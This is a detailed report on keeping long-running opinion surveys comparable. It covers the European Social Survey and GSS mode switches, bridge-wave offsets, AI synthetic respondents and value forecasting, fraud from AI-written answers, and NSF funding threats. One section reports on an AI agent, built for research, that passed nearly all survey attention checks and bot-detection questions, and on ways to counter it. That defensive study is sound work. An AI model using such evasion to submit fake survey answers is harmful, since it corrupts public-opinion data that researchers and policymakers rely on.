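This is good evidence that the order of the two modes matters little once a survey uses both. It is weaker evidence about the link to the old series, because each group mixed web and face-to-face answers, and neither reproduced the method used from 1972 to 2018. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* offers a partial remedy, with separate weights for people who answered an interviewer and people who used the web. An analyst could then continue the old series with the interviewed group alone. But people now have some choice of mode, and those who wait for an interviewer may differ from the others in ways that no weight captures. NORC advises against analysing a single mode.

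### How the European Social Survey prepared its switch

The ESS used only face-to-face interviews in its first nine rounds, from 2002 to 2018. During the pandemic, nine countries had to let people fill in the Round 10 questionnaire themselves, on the web or on paper. *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round* (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2026) explains that this went well enough for the ESS to follow the advice of a strategic review and move every country to self-completion. The ESS wanted all countries to switch at the same time because, if Norway changed in one round and Portugal in another, a comparison of the two would mix national differences with differences of method.

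Round 12 of the European Social Survey (ESS), which began in September 2025, is a bridge wave. Of the 31 countries expected to take part, 28 planned to interview about half of their respondents face to face and let the other half complete the questionnaire themselves. Cyprus, Israel and Latvia chose self-completion only. From Round 13, in 2027 and 2028, the ESS will use self-completion everywhere. Czechia already used self-completion in Round 11, while the other countries used interviews, so the ESS kept the Czech data out of the main series. *Second release of Round 11 data now available* lists them separately.

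The ESS planned to publish the first Round 12 data in November 2026 and the rest in April 2027. There was no sign of the first release by early December, so the evidence on how much the switch changes answers still comes mostly from Round 10.

### Who responds and who is missing

Self-completion need not produce a response rate as low as the GSS had in 2021. British fieldworkers on the European Social Survey first sent a letter with a web link, then a reminder a week later. Two weeks after that they sent a paper questionnaire, then another reminder, and finally interviewers visited up to twice to ask people to take part. *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026), from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, gives interim response rates at the end of January, with two months of fieldwork left, of 39% for self-completion and 28% for face-to-face interviewing.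 Schanze, Hahn and colleagues found a much higher response rate in the self-completion round than in the interview rounds before and after it, in *Switching a Face-to-Face Survey to Self-Completion in Germany* (2026).

A higher response rate doesn't guarantee a better sample. Hanson and colleagues' early results suggest that in many countries self-completion misses people with little education more often than interviewing does, and that it also under-represents non-citizens. The age profile of self-completion samples may be more accurate, although they sometimes miss the young. Paper questionnaires help reach people who use the internet less. In Round 10, 84% of web respondents used the internet every day, compared with 53% of paper respondents. A web-only survey about AI would lose many of the people least likely to use AI, and would make it easier for the others to let an AI model write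 their answers.

The ESS excluded people from the self-completion half of Round 12 if they couldn't complete a questionnaire alone because of a disability or poor reading. It changed the rule after criticism. In Round 13, a fieldworker may go through the questionnaire with someone who could not otherwise take part, which Hanson and colleagues guess will apply to 2% or 3% of respondents. National teams will also usually have to make a special effort to reach any group whose share of the sample is more than 25% below its share of the population, such as a group that makes up 20% of the population but less than 15% of the sample.

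### How much the answers change

In *Comparison of ESS rounds 9 and 10*, Lugtig (2024) estimated the effect of the forced switch by comparing eight countries that changed to self-completion in Round 10 with twenty that kept interviewing. Israel also switched but was left out because it had no Round 9 data. If an answer shifted only in the countries that switched, the new method is the most likely cause. Average trust in other people, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from about 5.0 to 4.5 in the countries that switched and hardly moved in the others.

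Across 108 variables, the average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.11 standard deviations in the countries that switched and 0.04 in the rest. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, where the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, a shift of 0.11 is 5.5 points, or about 16 years of typical drift. Lugtig calls most of the effects small, which is fair for a study of a single round, but shifts of this size matter more to a body that tracks change.

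Some answers changed much more than the average. The share who called the state of education in their country "extremely bad" rose from 4% to 10%. The share who never used the internet fell from 20% to 7%, presumably because different people took part. The correlations between answers hardly changed. Researchers could therefore keep studying whether educated people are more trusting almost as before, but they could not keep plotting the average level of trust in the same way.

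Part of the effect probably comes from the absence of an interviewer, since people may be more willing to admit distrust on a form than to a stranger. If so, the new figures are more accurate, and the old ones understated distrust all along. The staff can measure the trend without deciding which figures are right, as long as they know the size of the difference between them.

Researchers in Finland tested the two methods more directly. Soon after the ordinary Round 10 interviews, they gave the same questionnaire to a second random sample, on the web and on paper. Average trust in politicians was 5.4 out of 10 among the roughly 1,580 people interviewed and 4.5 among the roughly 1,530 who filled in the form. The gap on a combined measure of political trust was 0.89 points, and 0.85 after adjusting for age, gender and education. The two samples answered at slightly different times, so a real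 change in trust may have contributed. Respondents who filled in the form were also more likely to give the same answer to all three questions about trust in other people (15% against 9%), which can be a sign of haste.

On sensitive subjects, the direction of the effect can vary by country. In Lugtig's eight countries, agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish rose from 72% to 81% after the switch. In Finland, people who filled in the form were slightly less tolerant of sexual minorities than those who spoke to an interviewer. Perhaps more liberal people returned the questionnaire in the eight countries, while in Finland the main effect was that people answered more frankly without an interviewer, but neither comparison can establish this. In *Responding as Expected*, Szeitl, Ságvári and Messing (2026) found that in Hungary, where homosexuality and immigration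 are both politically charged, attitudes to gay people and immigrants differed between the two methods even after weighting. The method also changed how those attitudes related to respondents' backgrounds, so Lugtig's reassuring result about correlations may not hold for the most sensitive questions.

### Splicing the old series to the new one

A bridge wave lets analysts join two series made with different methods. If $\hat p_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{new}}$ are the shares who give some answer under each method in the bridge wave, the offset is

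$$\hat\delta = \hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{old}}$$

A bridge wave uses both the old and new methods, and the offset is the new method's result minus the old one's. Analysts subtract this offset from every later figure to express it in terms of the old method. Suppose 48% of people approved of something in an early face-to-face wave. In the bridge wave, 50% approve face to face and 45% by self-completion, so the offset is −5 points. A later self-completion wave gives 47%, which becomes 52% after adjustment. Adjusted approval has therefore risen 4 points since the early wave, although the unadjusted figure has fallen by 1 point.

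The offset is a difference between two samples, so its standard error, $SE(\hat\delta)$, has the same formula as the standard error of a change between two waves, with $n$ now the number of people per method. The British target for Round 12 was 1,113 people per method. With a design effect of 1.5 and an evenly split question, the standard error is 2.6 points, which is more than attitudes change on average in seven years.

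This error has to go into any comparison across the switch. If $\hat p_a$ comes from a wave before the switch and $\hat p_b$ from one after it, and the bridge wave is separate from both, the adjusted change has the standard error

$$SE = \sqrt{SE(\hat p_a)^2 + SE(\hat p_b)^2 + SE(\hat\delta)^2}$$

With 2,000 people in each of the two waves, the first two terms alone would give 1.9 points. Adding the offset raises the total to 3.2, so the 4-point rise in the example could be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10. The smallest change the survey can reliably detect grows from 5.4 points, which a typical attitude takes 16 years to move, to 9.1 points, which takes about 27 years.

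Adding later waves does not reduce this error, because analysts subtract the same offset from all of them. The error affects any trend line that crosses the switch, but not comparisons between two self-completion waves. If a survey ran eight waves of 2,000 people over 14 years, changed method halfway through and used a separate bridge the size of the British one, the slowest drift that analysts could reliably detect would be about 0.51 points a year, compared with 0.30 if the method had never changed. With no bridge it would be about 0.61, so a bridge of this size recovers only about a third of the lost sensitivity. To cut the offset's standard error to one point, a country would need 7,500 people per method.

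Subtracting an estimated offset can also add more error on average than it removes. This happens when the true offset is smaller than the estimate's standard error, which is 2.6 points here. In Lugtig's comparison, a quarter of the variables shifted by 0.04 standard deviations or less, which is 2 points on an evenly split question. Adjusting only where the offset is statistically significant wouldn't solve this, because the estimates that pass the test will tend to be too large.

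### When pooling countries helps

If the offset for a question is the same everywhere, countries can share one estimate. With samples the size of Britain's in 28 countries, the standard error of the average offset falls from 2.6 points to 0.5. Changing the survey's method would then only slightly increase the smallest detectable change between two waves of 2,000, from 5.4 points to 5.6.

But true offsets may differ between countries, and then the average is wrong for each of them. Analysts can compromise by giving country $c$ a weighted mixture of its own offset and the average of all countries:

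$$\hat\delta_c^{*} = w\,\hat\delta_c + (1-w)\,\bar\delta, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE(\hat\delta_c)^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true offsets across countries. Analysts can estimate it from how much more the measured offsets vary than sampling error would explain. If they vary no more than that, $w$ is close to zero and analysts use the average offset for every country. The table gives the typical error in one country's offset under each approach, for 28 countries with 1,113 people per method.

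| Spread of true offsets, $\tau$ (points) | Error with the country's own offset | Error with the average offset | Error with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Lugtig found that the largest shifts were quite consistent across countries and concluded that one solution might serve the whole ESS. In Finland, however, trust in politicians fell by about 0.4 standard deviations, more than twice the shift in his eight countries, and tolerance of sexual minorities moved the other way. Pooling therefore seems reasonable for most questions but risky for political trust and sensitive social attitudes. The Round 12 data should settle this for each question by showing how much the offsets vary across as many as 28 countries.

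Offsets can also differ between groups. In Finland, the size of the gap depended on age for three of the six subjects examined. If self-completion lowers reported trust more among young people than among older people, a single national offset will create a generation gap where none existed, or hide a real one. A separate offset for a group that makes up a fifth of the sample has a standard error of 5.8 points in a single country, so generations can hardly be compared across the switch without pooling.

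### Choosing a method that will last

A new body has no existing face-to-face series, so it should use web and paper questionnaires from the start and send fieldworkers only to people who would otherwise be missing. It would still face the problem with any questions it copies from older surveys, because the earlier answers were collected in interviews. In Europe it could use the ESS offsets once they are available, if it contacts people in much the same way, because the offsets depend on who responds as well as on how they answer. In the United States it would have to rely on the rougher comparison from the GSS experiments of 2022 and 2024.

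Another method will presumably replace the web form in turn. When that happens, the body should run the old and new methods together in two waves instead of one. That would reduce the standard error of the British-sized offset from 2.6 points to 1.8. It would also reveal any large change in the offset between the waves. Such a change is likely if response rates fall faster under one method than the other.

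## Using AI models in the survey and keeping them out of the answers

The AI models tested so far can't answer a questionnaire as the public would, at least not accurately enough to show change over time. If one could, a monitoring body could save most of its fieldwork costs. These models can already fill in a questionnaire convincingly enough to pass for a person, so the body has to guard against responses written by AI even if it never uses a model itself.

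### Replacing respondents

A synthetic respondent is an AI model prompted to answer a survey as someone fitting a given description would. Researchers usually take the description, which includes details such as age, country and occupation, from a real respondent and compare the model's answers with that person's.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) compared language models' answers with real ones from a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about AI and work in the 27 countries of the European Union. Four models answered for about 12,600 people of working age, using detailed descriptions that even covered trust in institutions and contact with AI at work. The researchers combined the answers into three scores from 1 to 4, for general views of AI and digital technology, views of their effects on work, and views of particular uses, such as monitoring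 staff. The correlations between the language models' scores and the real ones ranged from 0.29 to 0.40. Ordinary statistical models trained on other respondents' answers reached 0.46 to 0.54.

A body that tracks the public needs accurate averages more than accurate predictions for individuals. On general views, two of the four models came within 0.02 of the true average. On particular uses, all four were too negative, by about 0.26 to 0.69. The smallest of those errors is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, more than three times the average shift when European Social Survey countries switched to self-completion. Nobody could have known which score to trust without the real survey.

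Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On ten GSS questions, the table was right 59% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On 16 World Values Survey questions, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%. The larger models did not beat the table on either survey.

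When Chen and colleagues asked the models for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, the models came much closer to the public's overall views. But they greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in some models' answers. A developer who relied on these estimates would think the public is far more divided than it is, and might leave a choice to each user when most people would accept the same default.

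Newer models may do better. Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a model can do this by always picking the more popular life. If 70% of people prefer one life, that model will agree with 70% of them, while two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can detect when the majority has changed, which is what a monitoring body needs to know.

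Developers can also train a model on survey answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which made its predictions for entirely new studies 36% more aligned with people's answers. Such a model would keep needing new human answers to stay current, so it could not replace the survey that produces them.

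### Adding predictions to interviews

Predictions can still make a human sample slightly more precise. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to do this in experiments, and the same idea works for a survey. Suppose the staff interview $n$ people and also have descriptions, $x$, of a much larger number $N$ whom they do not interview. If $y_i$ is a person's real answer and $f(x_i)$ the model's prediction, they can estimate the public's average as

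$$\hat\mu = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - \lambda f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average prediction, scaled by a factor $\lambda$. The second corrects it with the errors the staff observe among interviewees, so a biased model does not bias the result. With the best $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and answers. At 0.40, the best correlation in the Eurobarometer test, 2,000 interviews become as precise as about 2,380. The real gain would be smaller, because weighting already uses much of the same information about people.

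Models could be more useful before fieldwork. Researchers collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and used GPT-4 to predict 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even in studies published after the model's training data ended, but overstated their size. Staff choosing among twenty possible wordings could use a model to pick a few for a split-sample test with people.

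### Forecasting values

An AI system built around today's values may suit people badly in twenty years. One researcher has therefore proposed that developers consider where values are heading, and has used the GSS to test whether language models can predict this. The researcher gave a model results only up to a certain year, asked it to predict those for a later year, and compared the forecast with the actual results. The model's training data had to end before the later survey, since otherwise the model might reproduce a published figure.

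In the first test, an older OpenAI model with training data up to September 2021 used the 2010 results to forecast the 2024 results for 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change since 2010. It got the direction right for 14 of the 15 questions on which opinion moved, but usually predicted too little movement. The researcher also reports that models beat statistical methods, such as extending the past trend in a straight line, by a factor of 2.2. The advantage over assuming no change, a factor of 1.4, is the safer figure because it is the only one documented in the detailed results.

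Even this advantage would matter little to a body that runs its own survey, because it would have newer data. The researcher also lists the 2018 results for five of the questions. Using those results as forecasts for 2024 would have given an average error of 4.6 points, compared with 9.8 for the model's forecasts.

The second test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before fieldwork for the 2024 wave began. The share of Americans who said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval of 66% to 72%, but the actual figure was 54.7%. Its forecast of support for legalising marijuana was also too high, at 73% against an actual 68.5%.

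The test was somewhat unfair to the model because the prompt told it to answer as a social scientist in 2021 and left out the 2022 wave, in which the share had slipped to 61%. Another warning was available by 2023, when the share who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell to 64%, from 71% in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

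### Whether the survey's methods caused the reversal

NORC's return to interviewers after the mostly web-based 2021 wave could explain part of the fall since then. It can't explain much of the fall since 2022, because NORC used the same design in 2022 and 2024. The share of respondents whom NORC first offered an interview rose only from 43% to 46%, according to the counts in the General Social Survey's *modesequence* variable. Even if that group gave the accepting answer 10 points less often, this shift would have lowered the result by about 0.2 points. The result fell by 6.5 points from 2022 to 2024, and sampling error is unlikely to explain that either, since the standard error is roughly 1.8 points.

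The 2021 peak is less certain. The researcher's percentages match the raw counts in the General Social Survey's *homosex* table, so they seem to lack the weights that correct for who responded. The makeup of the 2021 sample differed from that of earlier ones, which may have made the rise before 2021 look steeper and the later fall look larger.

Gallup's separate series also shows the reversal. By May 2026 the share who found gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable had fallen to 62%, its lowest since 2016, with most of the decline among Republicans. But support in the GSS for legal abortion for any reason edged up from 59% to 60% between 2022 and 2024, so a forecaster who had assumed a general conservative turn would also have been wrong.

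GPT-4o's failure is a poor guide to what current models can do, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test with a 2026 model. But a clean test needs a survey wave from after the model's training data end, and the GSS runs only every two years. A model with a ten-year forecasting record would be ten years out of date. GPT-4o's long-range forecasts also give little reason for confidence. After the researcher adjusted them for past errors, the 80% range for support for legal marijuana in 2050 ran from 57% to 103%.

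### Aligning AI to a forecast made by AI

If a developer trained its models on the values another model had predicted for 2040, and millions of people asked those models for moral advice, some of those people would probably move towards the predicted values. The 2040 survey would then come closer to the forecast partly because the developer had acted on it. Even a forecast that would otherwise have been wrong could appear accurate, and nobody could tell how much of the agreement was due to good prediction.

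Whether this happens depends on how much models influence people's values, which researchers can measure. In one experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people judged a set of moral dilemmas alone. A week later, some of them discussed 20 dilemmas with a model programmed with a particular moral outlook before judging again. The researchers tested everyone again two weeks after that. A monitoring body could run a larger version with its panel and follow people for years.

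The researcher who tested GPT-4o would prefer to forecast what people would value if they had plenty of time to reflect and no material scarcity. In the 2024 GSS, 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter, which the researcher treats as a hint of how views might change as people grow richer. But rich and poor people also differ in education and much else, so poorer people might not adopt those views if their incomes rose. Such a forecast could not be tested, because nobody can survey people living under those conditions, and whoever chose the conditions would largely decide the result. The researcher accepts that a forecast has no moral authority and should not override what people want now without a democratic mandate.

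A safer use would be for the staff to record forecasts before each wave and publish them alongside the results. If a forecast was far off, they would check the questionnaire for a mistake before announcing a change in public opinion. The forecasts should not be used in training.

### AI-written answers

Online surveys usually screen out careless people and simple bots with trick questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It also got past logic puzzles and questions meant to expose machines by asking for something most people can't do. Such an agent could bias a result without making it look strange. If 5% of the answers to an evenly split question were fake and all on one side, the result would move by 2.5 points, about seven years of typical change.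 The real trend would still show if the fake share stayed constant, but a share that grew from wave to wave would create a false trend.

How often this happens is in dispute. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a detection tool from Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than AI models. In trials, the tool caught all 125 questionnaires that AI systems had filled in and wrongly flagged none of the 124 from people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool. An agent built to avoid detection might also escape a tool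 that caught ordinary chatbots.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the debate mixes up three risks. The first is that a person asks a chatbot for help with an answer, the second is that they give an agent the link to a whole questionnaire, and the third is that they set up agents that join a panel and answer survey after survey unaided. The researchers argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that panel companies can detect the third from account histories and devices. One of the researchers works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, and a monitoring body can do more about some of these risks than others.

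Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, are the most exposed, because one person can open many accounts and earn money from each. People cheated these panels long before chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people share advice on getting into surveys and trade Mechanical Turk identities. Existing checks give a monitoring body little reason to expect that it can keep such a panel clean for decades.

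### Sampled addresses, paper forms and visits

A survey that draws addresses at random and invites one adult at each is much harder to flood. To submit a thousand questionnaires, a fraudster would need the login codes from a thousand sampled homes. This protection costs money because many letters go unanswered. Wells and colleagues report that in the web-first half of the 2022 GSS, NORC sampled 11,168 households to get 2,004 completed questionnaires, or between five and six households for each. The Baltimore Area Survey sent up to four letters to each address and promised $5 for a completed questionnaire.

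Address sampling does not stop a genuine respondent from giving the questionnaire to an AI agent, but the way the body pays people could make this less tempting. In Round 12 the European Social Survey required countries that used postal invitations to give people an incentive whether or not they took part, so nobody had to submit a questionnaire to earn it. A short questionnaire also helps, because people have less reason to hand over a task that takes ten minutes.

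Paper forms discourage AI use because they are awkward to automate: someone still has to tick the boxes and post the form. Respondents can still copy answers from a chatbot onto paper, however. Paper forms also cost more to process than web answers. For Round 13, Hanson and colleagues plan to have staff enter the data from each paper questionnaire twice to catch typing errors.

The strongest check is to visit a random subset of the web respondents. A fieldworker could confirm that each respondent exists, ask whether they filled in the questionnaire themselves and repeat a few factual questions. If 200 visits found no fakes, the staff could be 95% confident that fakes made up less than 1.5% of the web sample. Visits are expensive, so a body with 2,000 respondents might check 200 in its first wave and fewer later if it found nothing. It should never stop checking, because AI agents will improve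 and old results will become invalid.

### Translation, coding and interviewing

Models can help with a survey while people still provide the answers. The European Social Survey plans to add a model's draft to its team translation procedure in Round 13, so that human reviewers can compare it with other drafts. This suits new questions, but staff should keep the existing translations of old core questions unchanged.

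Models are faster than people at coding, which means sorting answers given in respondents' own words into categories. Yan (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Code “Other/Specify” Responses in Surveys*, reports that NORC's panel, AmeriSpeak, codes each response in 0.7 seconds with AI and is expanding the practice. Accuracy depends on the question. *An Empirical Investigation into the Utility of Large Language Models* found that two commercial models were 97% accurate on straightforward questions and 88% to 91% accurate on complex ones. Langer Research's *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses* reported worse results, with badly chosen categories and missed nuance.

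Those tests mostly treat human coding as correct, although human coders disagree too. NORC tried a better standard after the 2024 GSS. It asked people one open question about the country's most important problem and another about their household, and had them sort their own answers into the survey's categories. Researchers can compare those choices with the codes from human coders and from three models, each given two prompts. A monitoring body could do the same with a few hundred people in every wave.

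A model can also ask follow-up questions. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that asked them to say more and coded their answers during the conversation. Human researchers wrote the main questions. The published version, *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), describes the chatbots' performance as moderate. Because each person gets different follow-ups, and a follow-up can hint at an answer, the body should use chatbots only after respondents have finished the core.

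### Logging the model as part of the method

Replacing the model that codes survey answers can change the results even if nobody's opinion has changed. Suppose 10% of people name AI as the country's biggest problem in each of two successive waves. In the first wave, the model codes 90% of answers correctly, whether or not they name AI. It correctly counts 9% of people and wrongly adds another 9%, a tenth of everyone else, so the result is 18%. In the second wave, a newer model is 97% accurate and the result is 12%. Concern would appear to have fallen by a third because the coding improved.

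The staff should therefore record the exact model and version, the date, the full prompt and the settings. They should also keep every answer the model received, every output and every human correction. The version matters most, because D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that different models gave quite different results, while changing the setting that controls randomness made little difference. Companies withdraw old models, so for coding answers, the body should prefer a model whose files it can download and keep.

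If the coding model changes, the staff can keep the codes comparable across waves by recoding the original answers, as the coders did with the Detroit answers from 1955. At 0.7 seconds each, recoding 20,000 answers from ten waves would take less than four hours. Before adopting a new model, the staff should recode the whole series with it, have people check a random sample from each wave, and publish the old and new codes together.

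## Paying for the work over decades

Bridge waves and home visits are useful only if the monitoring body can still afford them in its twentieth wave. A survey on the scale of the General Social Survey (GSS) costs about $7.5 million every two years. Governments and AI companies could easily pay that once, but someone has to keep paying it long after the idea has stopped being new. Any funding source can fail, and some failures damage a series much more than others.

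| Source of money | What can make it fail | What the series loses |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable grants from one agency | The agency changes its priorities or loses its budget | Whole waves |
| Subscriptions from member countries | A government stops paying | One country's record |
| A separate sponsor in each country | A national team cannot raise the money in time | Countries, and a common date for the wave |
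| Paid modules | Sponsors lose interest in the subject | Income that helped to cover fixed costs |
| A levy on AI companies | A legislature repeals it | All the income at once |
| Yearly gifts from AI companies | The giver withdraws or goes out of business | Whole waves, and perhaps the public's trust |
| An endowment | Investments do badly or survey costs rise quickly | Some of the sample |

### One agency, one grant at a time

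The National Science Foundation (NSF) has been the main sponsor of the GSS since 1972. Every few years it holds a competition to choose who will run the next waves. In its 2024 call, *General Social Survey Competition*, NSF expected to pay $14 million to $16 million over four years for the 2026 and 2028 waves. The money was to cover fieldwork, documentation, a data archive, help for users, an advisory board and the American part of an international survey, but it could not be spent on analysing the results.

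The grant that followed was about half as large. NSF awarded NORC $7,998,747 for September 2025 to August 2027, according to HigherGov's *GSS*, a copy of the federal record. This was roughly what NSF had set aside for one wave in its call. The type of grant also changed. NSF had planned a continuing grant, which it pays in instalments and intends to extend if it has the funds. NSF's *GSS*, another copy of the award record, lists a standard grant, for which NSF commits the whole sum at the start with no promise of further funding.

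NSF could still fund the 2028 wave, either by extending the current grant through amendments, as it did the previous one, or by making a second grant. HigherGov's *Gss* shows that the previous grant, for 2022 and 2024, grew from $5.1 million to $16.9 million in this way. There was no sign of an extension or a second grant by early December 2026, and the current grant ends before 2028 begins. NORC will therefore probably need a decision during the fiscal year that started on 1 October 2026, when NSF also plans to close the unit that pays for the survey.

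Even when NSF renewed its support on time, the money bought less and less. NSF offered between $10 million and $15 million for the 2010 and 2012 waves. The upper limit for 2026 and 2028 was $16 million, but it would have had to be about $22 million to keep up with American consumer prices, which had risen by roughly half. A sponsor that doesn't raise funding with inflation can shrink a survey considerably without deciding to cut it.

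### The plan to close the social science directorate

NSF's Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences provides 63% of federal funding for academic research in the social and psychological sciences, according to the American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Proposed Elimination of the Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences* (2026). On 3 April 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half and dissolve the directorate. NSF's leaders reportedly told staff that day that they would start dissolving it before Congress acted on the request.

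They seem to have done so. Clancy (2026), in *Social science at the NSF*, noted in May that NSF's social science directorate had made essentially no research awards so far that year. On 17 August NSF published 12 calls for proposals in basic research. None came from the social science directorate, according to *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) by the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), which lobbies for these fields. Eight days later NSF also left the directorate out of its graduate fellowships, ending support there for subjects including political science and public policy.

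An NSF spokesperson told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the directorate "has not been shut down". But *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026) also reports a hiring freeze, and a former programme director said that NSF was not replacing colleagues whose terms ended. If money did arrive, too few people would be left to issue a call for proposals quickly and manage the applications.

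For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion and rejected a proposed 57% cut, according to a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee. Congress also said that no directorate's funding should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF cut funding for the social sciences by 40% anyway, although the agency's research account received the same amount as in 2024.

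The House and Senate disagree about NSF's funding for fiscal 2027. The House bill would cut it by 20%, to $7.0 billion, and does not mention the directorate, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reported that Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase in November. Neither bill has become law. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and COSSA expects Congress to extend it (*Issue 23 (December 1)*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January and may rewrite any unfinished spending bills, according to COSSA's *Issue 22 (November 17)* (2026).

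On 9 November a group of scientists and scientific societies sued the administration in federal court in Massachusetts (Raw Story, *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science*, 2026). They argue that the unilateral decision to close the directorate breaks the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions (Spitalniak, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*, 2026). If they win, the court might make NSF keep the directorate, but it is much less likely to tell NSF which surveys to fund.

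The GSS could survive the closure. NSF has said that it will move grants that "align with Administration priorities" to other parts of the agency, and the survey began nineteen years before the directorate, which dates from 1991. NSF's education budget paid for part of the previous grant. NORC plans to use AI to code answers and help interviewers, so the current award is also filed under artificial intelligence, which may make it easier to place elsewhere. Still, the next wave now depends on a dispute that has little to do with the survey's quality.

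NSF also funds two other big social surveys, the American National Election Studies and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. The election studies, which interview voters before and after elections, have an award of up to $5.2 million that runs until 31 August 2028, according to the grants database FindGrants. The award covers the 2026 wave but ends about ten weeks before the 2028 presidential election. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics has followed American families for longer than any other survey of its kind. The Population Association of America's *Statement on Threats to National Science Foundation SBE Directorate* (2026) calls the panel study's future "unclear" if the directorate disappears. All three surveys depend at least partly on that directorate, so researchers could lose them all at about the same time.

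### The cuts of 1981 and 1982

The Reagan administration tried something similar in 1981. Its budget office proposed cutting NSF's money for social and behavioural science by three quarters, but the proposal failed in the House, according to Social Science Space's *Academic Funding* (2016). Clancy recounts that Congress still cut the funding that year, taking back $10 million of the $33 million it had already approved and later restoring $1 million. The administration then asked to cut another $14 million from the remaining $24 million, and Congress agreed to cut $6.4 million. That left under $18 million, little more than half of the original sum.

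Some of the reluctance concerned NSF's purpose. The chair of the responsible Senate subcommittee wrote that the agency's "central core" was mathematics, natural science and engineering, and wanted compelling evidence before supporting any growth in social science. Social Science Space's *Academic Funding* (2014) finds much the same language in a House committee report about thirty years later.

The GSS survived, and it conducted interviews in 1983 and 1984. An established survey can evidently withstand a deep cut to the programme that funds it. But NSF's social science funding did not regain its 1980 value until 1996. A new monitoring body might not last that long, because it would have completed only a few survey waves and have hardly any users to defend it.

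In the early 1980s Congress cut funding but NSF kept its social science programmes, so they could grow again when the politics changed. Now Congress has largely maintained NSF's total budget, but the agency is dismantling its social science directorate. Wendy Naus, COSSA's executive director, told McMurray that once the directorate has gone, "it's going to be nearly impossible to bring it back."

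McMurray attributes the agency's freedom to Congress's habit of setting NSF's total budget in law and mostly letting the agency's experts decide how to divide it. For decades this protected research from politicians, but it now does little to protect research from the agency itself. A monitoring body that relies on government money could ask for its own line in the budget, so that only the legislature could remove it. But a separate line is also easier to attack. Clancy recalls that Senator William Proxmire began his "Golden Fleece" awards for wasteful spending in 1975 by mocking an NSF study of why people fall in love. A survey that asks people whether an AI should talk like a friend would be just as easy to mock. On balance, a separate line still seems better, because opponents would have to win a vote to remove it.

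### Spreading the bill across countries

The member states of the European Social Survey (ESS) pay subscriptions towards its central organisation, and each country also pays for its own fieldwork. The survey can therefore continue if any one government drops out, but that country's record will have a gap. Israel has no data for Round 9. Greece missed four rounds in a row, from 2012 to 2018, so the ESS has no record of how Greek opinion changed through most of the country's debt crisis.

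If each sponsor had a 5% chance of failing to pay for any given wave, a survey with one sponsor would have only a 36% chance of completing 20 waves, or forty years, without a gap. A survey with 30 independent national sponsors would almost certainly continue, but only about 11 of the 30 countries would have an unbroken series. In practice the failures would not be independent, because a recession or a pandemic hits many budgets at once.

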